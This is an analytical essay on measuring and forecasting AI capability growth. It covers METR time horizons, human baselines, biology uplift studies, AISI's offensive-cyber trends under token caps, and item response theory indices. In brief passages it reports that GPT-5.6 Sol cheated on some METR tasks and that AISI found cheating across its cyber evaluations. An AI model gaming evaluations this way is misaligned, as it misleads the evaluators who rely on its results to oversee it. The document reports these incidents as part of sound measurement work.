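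Models could have a similar limit. Suppose a model fails 2% of tasks, whatever their length, through simple slips such as saving a file under the wrong name. Its 50% and 80% horizons could both double every four months for years, and it would still have no 99% horizon. If its developer then cut the slips to 0.5%, the 50% horizon would hardly move, but a 99% horizon would appear. A forecast extrapolated from the 50% and 80% horizons would have missed both the long delay and the sudden arrival.

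METR's expectation may still be right if better training reduces every kind of failure at the same pace. But the agreement between the 50% and 80% trends can't show this, because those two thresholds provide almost no information about rare failures on easy tasks.

Low success rates raise the same difficulty, and they may matter more for dangerous capabilities. An attacker who can retry many times might need only a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 1% horizon of about 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, but the longest tasks METR had given the model took a person about 30 hours.

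## Thresholds set by human performance

A 50% reliability threshold requires a model to succeed at the same rate on a ten-minute task as on a month-long one. Evaluators can instead set the threshold at the level people achieve on each task, but they must then decide which people to use for comparison.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test where novices score 5%, the average expert 22% and the best expert 45%. If the log-odds of its score rise by one a year, it passed the novices about two years ago and the average expert five months ago, and it will pass the best expert in about eight months. Which human score is used as the threshold changes the date but not the growth rate, because each human score stays constant.

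None of these comparisons measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. If novices score 5% on their own and 20% with the model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a fourfold increase. A model can outscore experts and still give novices little uplift, perhaps because they don't know which of its answers to trust.

### Where the two curves cross

METR recorded how long its human testers took to complete tasks and how often they succeeded. The 2026 online post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these success rates as the threshold, measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At these rates, the first horizon would grow about 80-fold in a year and the second 3.4-fold.

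On METR's fitted curves, the testers succeed half the time at tasks of 98 minutes. GPT-5 reaches that rate at 137 minutes, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

On a chart of log-odds against the logarithm of task length, both curves become straight lines that slope downwards. The 50% horizon is where the model's line meets a horizontal line. The human-relative horizon is where it meets another falling line, and when two lines meet at a narrow angle, a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. In the notation of METR's formula, the crossing is at

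h × (h/H)^(B/(β − B))

where h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B are the testers'. The testers' slope is about 0.56 and GPT-5's is about 0.84, so the exponent is 2, and 137 minutes times the square of 137/98 gives about 268 minutes.

The crossing point would grow quickly even if the models' slope never changed. With an exponent of 2, it is proportional to the cube of the 50% horizon, so it doubles three times as often. This shortens a doubling time of 6.8 months to 2.3 months. Most of the difference between the published doubling times of 6.8 and 1.9 months can therefore come from measuring models against human performance that falls as tasks get longer.

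If the slopes also converge, growth has no limit. Here GPT-5's 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes and only its slope changes:

| Model's slope | Exponent | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.70 | 4 | 8.7 hours |
| 0.63 | 8 | 33 hours |
| 0.60 | 14 | 250 hours |
| 0.58 | 28 | 27,000 hours |
| 0.56 | Infinite | The lines never cross |

A model has an infinite horizon on this measure if it beats the testers at every task length, even if both fail almost every time. Its 50% horizon could become infinite only if its success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer.

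The post therefore fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case 2 September 2026. A statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gives the hyperbola 99% of the weight against an exponential, but only 45% for the 50% horizon. The post warns that these weights depend heavily on which models the fit includes.

### The case against a fixed 50%

The post argues that the 50% threshold isn't based on what people can do on long tasks. On METR's curve, the testers succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones, so it isn't clear why an AI should have to succeed at 50% of month-long tasks to count as "human-level". The long tasks on METR's trend may be harder as well as longer, more like proving a tricky theorem than doing many easy jobs in a row. That could explain the low success rates, even though many people feel that a competent engineer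 could finish a month's work if given the month.

A 50% threshold doesn't mark human-level performance. The 3% figure is much weaker evidence, because it is extrapolated from tasks that take less than a day and describes one contractor working alone on an unfamiliar project. The calculation also seems to use a 720-hour month. Using METR's month of 167 working hours would give about 7%.

As the author accepts, a fixed level is still better when a job needs a certain reliability no matter who does it. Many dangerous uses have such a requirement. An attack that works half the time does the same damage whether or not a human expert could have carried it out.

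### How good the human curve is

METR plays down its testers' success rates because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. It encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not complete in a reasonable time. Some gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability, so the human curve partly measures patience. The testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR, which expects that top engineers would be faster.

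To allow for this, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also considers stronger, hypothetical human testers. If people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, models would overtake them at every task length on 28 December 2026. At 80%, the date would be 16 April 2027. A large change in the human standard thus moves the date by less than eight months.

That stability offers limited reassurance, because every hyperbola reaches infinity at some date and the fit could only determine when. Extending the trend in the models' slopes instead gives a date around 2029, with wide error bounds. A commenter noted that if slopes change steadily, the formula makes the logarithm of the horizon, not the horizon itself, follow a hyperbola. The author acknowledged that a curve derived from the formula was a possible alternative but didn't fit one.

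The estimate of the current level is very unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 came out as the author was finishing, and its slope almost matched the testers', which put its human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Against the testers who succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon was 35.9 minutes, slightly less than the 39.4 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author cautioned against reading much into the larger figure, because the human curve gives a success rate of a few in a million at that length and METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Even within that range the human data are thin, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its newer suite.

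### How the projections fared

METR has since enlarged its suite and removed the penalty that made its curves too shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's 50% and 80% horizons as they stood in October 2026, and the ratio between them gives each model's slope. The last column of this table uses the post's human curve, which comes from before these changes:

| Model | Released | Slope | Crossing with the testers' curve |
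|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.77 | About 90 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.83 | About 90 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.60 | Over a trillion hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.96 | About 45 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.75 | About 230 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 0.80 | About 4,000 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 has fallen from 444 billion minutes to about 90 hours, although the model is the same. The slopes don't approach the testers' 0.56 over time either. Only Opus 4.6 comes close, and its curve depends the most on the fitting method. METR (2026) compared fits, and the single slope for all models that predicted best works out at about 0.84. With that slope, the human-relative horizon would still grow three times as fast as the 50% horizon, but it would never become infinite.

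The exponential trend did better than the hyperbola. Starting from GPT-5's 269 minutes in August 2025, a doubling time of 1.9 months gives about 80 hours by April 2026, within the table's wide range. But every crossing in the table is extrapolated, because it is longer than METR's longest task.

The September 2026 date passed without a proper test. METR's October figures included no model newer than Mythos Preview, and the one attempt to measure a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, led to a dispute over the pass criterion because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 report by eWeek, a technology news site. Excluding the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

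### Which experts, and which of their scores

In biology, evaluators usually compare models with a single expert score, which avoids estimates that go to infinity, but the date at which models "exceed experts" still varies a lot between tests. AISI compared models with people who had PhDs or similar expertise. Models first beat these experts on open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024 (expert score 38%), on written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024 (44% in biology), and on troubleshooting with images in mid-2025 (42% to 64%, depending on the task).

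The first of those dates would also have been later with a stronger expert. By late 2025 the best models scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than AISI's expert baseline of 38%. If their log-odds rose steadily between those two scores, they would have passed an expert who scores 50% about ten months after they passed AISI's baseline.

Whether a model passes a threshold based on expert performance also depends on how the evaluator summarizes the experts' scores. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. It would have passed a threshold set at the median expert's score but not one set at the best expert's.

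OpenAI used three different summaries of expert performance as thresholds when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On virology troubleshooting, all the models it compared beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, all of them scored below the expert consensus score of 54%. On a test of practical know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the consensus score of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly passed it with 81.67%. For a fourth test, OpenAI set the threshold at the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%. That threshold is based on only 12 experts, so one or two strong scorers could change it.

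These were different tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the summary. But an expert consensus is usually harder to match than a typical expert's performance, because experts can correct one another's mistakes. If three experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time.

How the experts took the test also affects their score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the AI model Beam scored 52% on the text-only virology questions, compared with 21.1% for experts. It notes that on a companion test about human pathogens, the experts answered only questions chosen for their own fields, while models answer every question. Experts would probably score lower on the whole set, so this favours them. On the other hand, they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues,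 which is not how experts solve problems at work.

### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly by giving biology novices written and computer-based problems, with either several AI models or only the internet to help. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without. On the human-pathogen test, they scored 41.3% and 10.4%. The uplift was larger on the human-pathogen test in percentage points (31 against 23) but larger on the virology test as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0). The study's main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Their adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models, at just over 17% compared with about 5%.

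Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, above the experts' 32.5%, but novices with models scored 25.3%, below the experts.

The gap was wider in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

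Partial credit gave a more positive result, since participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An evaluator would have found some uplift from the models of mid-2025 by counting steps, but none by requiring more full completions. Uplift was already clear in written work, where AISI found that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol.

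A trend in uplift also needs a stable comparison group. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with only the internet, and 10%, 20% and 40% with three successive models. Uplift grows from twofold to fourfold to eightfold when measured against the internet, but it looks flat when measured against the previous model, because each model doubles the success rate. The internet baseline is becoming harder to keep fixed because search engines now include AI answers. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to avoid Google's AI answers.

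In one of its biochemistry tests, OpenAI compares each model with the previous one and would investigate further if the score rose by 30 points. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, up from 31.0% for its predecessor. If the next three models each gained 20 points, the score would pass 90% without prompting further investigation.

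## Token budgets and test ceilings in the cyber trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. By May, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were far above either trend line. The November estimate was the same at 50% and 80% reliability, and the published February estimate is for 80%, so the choice of reliability level probably doesn't explain the drop. Several other things changed between the two estimates.

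### The period, the models and the tasks

The eight-month trend began in early 2023, when the best models could complete half of cyber tasks of less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete half of those of over an hour. AISI called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The 4.7-month trend began only in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering.

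Both figures could be correct for the same history. If the horizon doubled every eight months on average over the 30 months from January 2023, it doubled 3.75 times. If it doubled every 4.7 months in the last nine of those months, about 1.9 of the doublings came in that period. That leaves about 1.8 for the first 21 months, or one every 11 months or so. On these assumptions, progress sped up in late 2024, and the difference between the figures doesn't require anything new to have happened between November 2025 and February 2026.

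Progress on other measures also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of benchmark scores to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Any trend that starts in late 2024 leaves out the earlier, slower years.

The starting date also mattered in Lyptus Research's cyber study, where the doubling time since 2019 was 1.7 times the doubling time since 2024. AISI's two figures differ by the same factor. The close match is partly luck, since the periods differ, but Lyptus estimated both of its rates in one study at the same reliability level.

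The models and the task lengths changed too. AISI's 2025 report covered models released up to October of that year, and all its cyber task lengths came from experts' estimates. By May 2026, AISI had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. If the new timings made long tasks longer relative to short ones, growth would look faster even without better models. AISI also cut the runs per task from ten to five for GPT-5 and later models on its easier tasks, which makes each result noisier but shouldn't bias the trend.

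### The 2.5-million-token cap

AISI stops every attempt used for this trend at 2.5 million tokens. A model that would have succeeded after 3 million tokens is scored as failing, so the token budget is in effect part of the pass criterion.

A token budget runs out faster than its size suggests when it includes what a model reads as well as what it writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which reuses some of AISI's cyber results, counts both. By that count, a model that rereads 100,000 tokens of its earlier work before each action would use up 2.5 million tokens in 25 actions.

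AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. It accepts that the cap and its simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) both lead it to understate what models can do.

The token cap used to lower scores only slightly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on an international joint testing exercise, found that two models achieved the vast majority of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, one of the models gained almost nothing from a much larger budget.

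That began to change with models released in November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tests with much larger limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained, but less. AISI couldn't separate how much of the improvement came from the models and how much came from the scaffolds, which condensed earlier work so that a model could keep going.

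*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers ten models on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap.

Many short attempts are unlikely to give the same result as one long attempt, even though 25 attempts at 2 million tokens use as many tokens in total as one at 50 million. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, nearly every attempt that stops at 2 million will therefore fail.

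The low cap also doesn't reflect any limit on real attackers. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which would be unlikely to deter a criminal trying to break into a company. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold for safeguards.

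### How a fixed cap changes the growth rate

If a larger token budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would move up and the doubling time would stay the same, as with a change of reliability level. The doubling time changes when some models gain more than others.

Suppose the best model today has a horizon of two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The best model a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes at 2.5 million. The doubling time at the low budget is therefore four months, but the doubling time at the high budget depends on what the older model could have done with more tokens:

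| Older model's horizon at 50 million tokens | Its gain from the larger budget | Doubling time at 2.5 million | Doubling time at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2-fold | 4.0 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 hour 45 minutes | 7-fold | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 3 hours | 12-fold | 4.0 months | 5.4 months |

Compared with a large budget, the low cap makes growth look slower in the top row and faster in the bottom row. The bottom-row result would happen if old models could do the longer tasks but needed a lot of tokens, and new models had mainly learned to do them with fewer.

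Real models have changed in both ways. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that newer models use fewer tokens on the cyber tasks they can solve, which moves the result towards the bottom row. But they also solve harder tasks that older models couldn't do at any budget tested, and this effect has been stronger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) reports that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The two-hour and 14-hour horizons in the example are AISI's rough figures for the frontier at the two budgets. The older model is invented, and the top row happens to match the 60% figure.

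If the same 60% applied to the trend since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 2.9 months. This conversion is rough because the two trends cover different models.

A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. Results vary a lot around this pattern, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

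Studies disagree somewhat about what newer models do better. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time but that the rate of gain per token shows no consistent trend. This is compatible with AISI's result if newer models mostly keep making progress for longer. A low token cap would still hide this improvement, because it stops a newer model at a point where an older one had already got stuck.

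METR (2026) suggests in a note on metrics that the raw score is fine if scores barely change with spending, but that the metric has to take spending into account if they keep rising. Scores on cyber tasks now clearly keep rising with spending.

### A suite that ends at twelve hours

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

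As with Opus 4.6 on METR's suite, there are too few failures to show where the success rate starts to drop. Six perfect results show that a model isn't weak, but they put almost no upper limit on how strong it could be. The next table shows the 80% horizon that METR's formula gives for three slopes. The calculation treats all six as ten-hour tasks and assumes that a model passes or fails each one consistently, so repeated runs add no information.

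| True success rate on ten-hour tasks | Chance of passing all six | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 1 | 80% horizon, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% | 53% | 39 hours | 23 hours | 15 hours |
| 95% | 74% | 134 hours | 48 hours | 22 hours |
| 99% | 94% | 2,100 hours | 250 hours | 50 hours |

A perfect score on the six tasks is unsurprising in every row, even though the horizons range from ten hours to about a year of full-time work. This is why AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend so far upwards. AISI notes that its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

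The doubling time also depends on the assumed curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and Mythos Preview followed seven months later. If Mythos Preview's horizon was ten hours, the horizon doubled every 1.3 months. If it was 2,100 hours, it doubled about every two weeks. Fithian's baseline method, which assumes the same slope for all models, would produce a definite estimate, but the slope would come mostly from weaker models' results on shorter tasks.

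The overshoot doesn't depend on the curve. At 4.7 months per doubling, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. With a slope of 0.6, a model with that horizon would pass a ten-hour task 46% of the time and all six less than 1% of the time. A steeper slope would lower both chances.

AISI's figure of two hours for the frontier at 2.5 million tokens is harder to reconcile with Mythos Preview's results. A model with a true 80% horizon of two hours would have at most about a 5% chance of passing all six long tasks, assuming a slope of 0.6 or more. The figure may be the height of the fitted trend line rather than the best model's horizon. AISI also used a penalised curve, which keeps the horizon estimate finite when there are almost no failures but makes it depend partly on the strength of the penalty.

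The 14-hour figure at 50 million tokens has a related weakness, because it is longer than any task in the suite. Raising the token budget removes the distortion caused by a low budget, but worsens the one caused by the suite's lack of longer tasks. The finding that newer models gain more from large budgets is well supported, since it also appears in plain success rates, but the 60% figure depends partly on extrapolation.

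Some analysts handle a test ceiling by excluding the models that reach it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows METR's rule and drops models with 50% horizons above 16 hours before fitting its trend. This avoids wild estimates but also removes the models most likely to show that growth has sped up.

### Checks from inside and outside AISI

AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure with each model removed in turn. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the difference from eight months. This check can't detect a problem that affects every model, such as badly estimated task lengths or the token cap.

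AISI also calculated a doubling time for the 80% time horizon in METR's software results, starting from OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. The result was 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR uses different tasks, so this is good evidence that AISI's rate isn't an artifact of its own test suite. METR's trend shows similarly fast growth over the whole period since late 2024, so it isn't evidence that hacking ability suddenly took off in early 2026.

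The Lyptus study is closer in subject, with 291 offensive cyber tasks and ten professional security experts. It reports results at 50% reliability, so it can't show whether an 80% trend would have grown at a different rate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's time horizons for the two newest frontier models as 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both were above the trend lines from 2019 and 2024, a few months before AISI saw a much larger overshoot.

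Lyptus also found that the token budget had a large effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million, as The Decoder reported. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months. AISI's increase from two hours to 14 equals about 13 months of progress at its doubling time of 4.7 months. A forecast of when models will reach a worrying horizon can therefore be off by about a year because the evaluator stopped the runs early.

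An earlier version of the Lyptus work shows the danger of comparing results across task suites. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five public benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, with a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in mid-2025. Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours by February 2026 would mean a doubling every 1.6 months, more than three times as fast as either study's trend. Much of that jump probably comes from changes in method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists using a single attempt per task among the first version's limitations.

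The choice of test suite also affects how far behind the frontier a model seems to be. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, performed like a February 2026 model on AISI's narrow cyber tasks but like a November 2025 model on the longer tests on simulated networks.

### What threshold choice can explain

The reliability level could explain the whole change only if the 50% horizon had kept doubling every eight months while the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7. Over the roughly 16 months from late 2024 to February 2026, the 50% horizon would have doubled 2 times and the 80% horizon 3.4 times, shrinking the ratio between them by a factor of 2.6. In METR's formula, a rise in slope from 0.6 to 1.0 would produce that change. METR's fitted slopes show no such rise and, if anything, fell over this period. AISI could settle the question by publishing the 50%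 trend for the same models.

The token cap is even less likely to explain the fall from eight months. AISI describes the cap as a way to keep results comparable over time, so it presumably applied to both estimates. The results at 50 million tokens suggest that it made recent growth look slower, so the fall would probably have been bigger with a larger budget. The 12-hour ceiling matters for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 but had little influence in February, when horizons were much shorter than the longest tasks.

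New human timings could explain part of the change. To explain all of it, they would have to have increased the times for the long tasks by a factor of 2.6 relative to the short ones. An error that large is possible in principle, but METR's data gave nearly the same rate with different tasks and human times.

Most of the fall in the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 probably reflects a real acceleration that began in 2024, which the first estimate averaged with slower years. It is unclear whether growth has sped up again since then. AISI had listed no newer doubling time by late November 2026. In July it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the recorded passes behind any new estimate harder to trust.

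## Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

AISI's cyber suite no longer has tasks that are hard for the best models. If AISI adds tasks that take a person a week, it will still need to measure the gap in ability between a model that fails some of them and a 2024 model that failed the old ones. Evaluators can do this with item response theory, which estimates each model's latent ability from its results on every task at once. They then measure growth in that ability instead of in any one score, so no single success rate has to serve as the threshold.

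### From school exams to AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Raw marks can't do this, because a student who scores 70% on an easy exam may know less than one who scores 50% on a hard exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that most AI benchmarks lack any comparable theory of what they measure.

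To the ability θ and difficulty b of the earlier logistic formula, the full method adds a discrimination a for each task, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The earlier formula is the case where the discrimination, a, is 1. Suppose two tasks both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 0.5 and the second has a discrimination of 2. Two models with abilities of −1 and 1 would pass the first task 38% and 62% of the time, and the second 12% and 88% of the time, so the second task separates the models much better.

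All of these numbers start as guesses. A computer uses them to predict how every model does on every task, then adjusts them until the predictions match the results as closely as possible. A task that a model is almost certain to pass or fail gives little information about that model's ability, so the estimates for weak models depend mostly on the easy tasks and the estimates for strong models depend mostly on the hard ones.

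### Joining an old suite to a new one

Two suites can share a scale if some models have taken both. In this invented example, each suite counts as one large task with a discrimination of 1, and the old suite's difficulty is set at 0:

| | Score on old suite | Score on new suite | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Model F | 95% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Model G | Not tested | 60% | 4.7 |

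Model F's 95% on the old suite is 2.9 in log-odds, so its ability is 2.9 if the old suite's difficulty is set to 0. Its 20% on the new suite is −1.4, so the new suite's difficulty must be 4.3. Model G's 60% on the new suite is 0.4, so its ability is 4.3 + 0.4 = 4.7. Models E and G have never taken the same test, but we can compare them because F took both suites.

The comparison depends on F. If F's true success rate on the old suite is 97%, its ability is 3.5, and the gap between E and G widens from 4.7 to 5.3, while the gap between F and G stays at 1.8. An error of two percentage points in F's score on the old suite therefore changes the apparent growth from E to F but not from F to G, which an analyst could easily mistake for a change of pace. A score of 100% on the old suite would be worse, because any sufficiently high ability would explain it.

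F's results also aren't enough to estimate the new suite's discrimination, because that requires results on both suites from at least two models of different ability. If the discrimination were 2 instead of 1, the gap between F and G would halve.

METR had a version of this problem when it enlarged its task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR couldn't directly compare growth rates on the old and new suites over the whole period because it hadn't re-estimated any models from before 2023. The longer tasks did reduce uncertainty at the top of the range, where the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

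Two indices that use the same formula can still be incomparable if too few results link their tests. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to an online page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. The company's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's because too few results connect the private and public tests.

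### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single task. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has low discrimination because its average score rises slowly as models improve.

The data included 1,324 scores, covering fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force estimated ability to rise over time. Estimated ability at the frontier still rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

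Those units mean little by themselves, so the study related them to METR's time horizons, and found

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

Steady growth in ability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months (confidence interval 3.4 to 5 months). Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence that pooling tests is better than picking one.

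The conversion is much less reliable over short periods. It puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 37 minutes and that of GPT-5 at about three hours, while METR measured 59 and 137 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 2.3 times according to the index and 1.2 times according to METR.

The scale is also unreliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve, and the study reports that it may have overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

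Epoch AI now builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks in much the same way. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini and its sibling o1-preview introduced reasoning models in September 2024, so that interval covers more than four months of progress.

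Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several growth curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Dating an acceleration is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a method that assumes a single break in the trend, but acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

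### Human time against difficulty for AI

A time horizon also puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, in this case human working time. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to show how difficulty depends on human time.

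The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat in the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned earlier.

On all 12 of the study's measures, the spline predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the gain came from a few GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two curves are nearly the same.

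The doubling time can change sharply where difficulty barely rises with task length. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty in log-odds, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds an eighth of a unit. Ability rises steadily by one unit every four months. The 50% horizon then takes less than two months to go from 3 minutes to 30, and more than 13 months to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Its doubling time jumps from about two weeks to four months, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout.

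A flat stretch can also make the growth rate depend on the reliability level. Take the same invented models from the point where the 50% horizon is one hour:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 hour | 3.5 minutes |
| Eight months later | 4 hours | 92 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 1.7 months |

All these models have the same slope when difficulty is measured in log-odds. The 80% horizon grows faster only because it is crossing the flat stretch, which the 50% horizon has already left. The models' ability has grown at the same pace as before, but an analyst who saw only the two doubling times might conclude that the models were becoming more reliable.

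This distortion has little effect on METR's published trend, because METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, which makes its horizons behave more like measures of ability than of time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimated abilities to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a visibly closer match than the spline's horizons gave. METR's chart is therefore a good guide to how fast ability has grown, but its labels in minutes are less accurate for models in the 2-to-15-minute range.

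So two doubling times are comparable only if doubling the horizon is about equally hard in both ranges. Both of AISI's cyber trends passed through horizons of 2 to 30 minutes. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the growth in those trends required little improvement in capability, though AISI's straight-line fit would hide much of that, as METR's does. Difficulty may also rise unevenly among tasks longer than those in METR's old suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't detect it.

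### METR's capability index

METR's own update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a capability index, the MCI, as well as time horizons. An ability index is more practical as tasks grow longer, because it can estimate a task's difficulty from the models' results without people first spending weeks on the task. In principle, it can also include tasks for which human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty.

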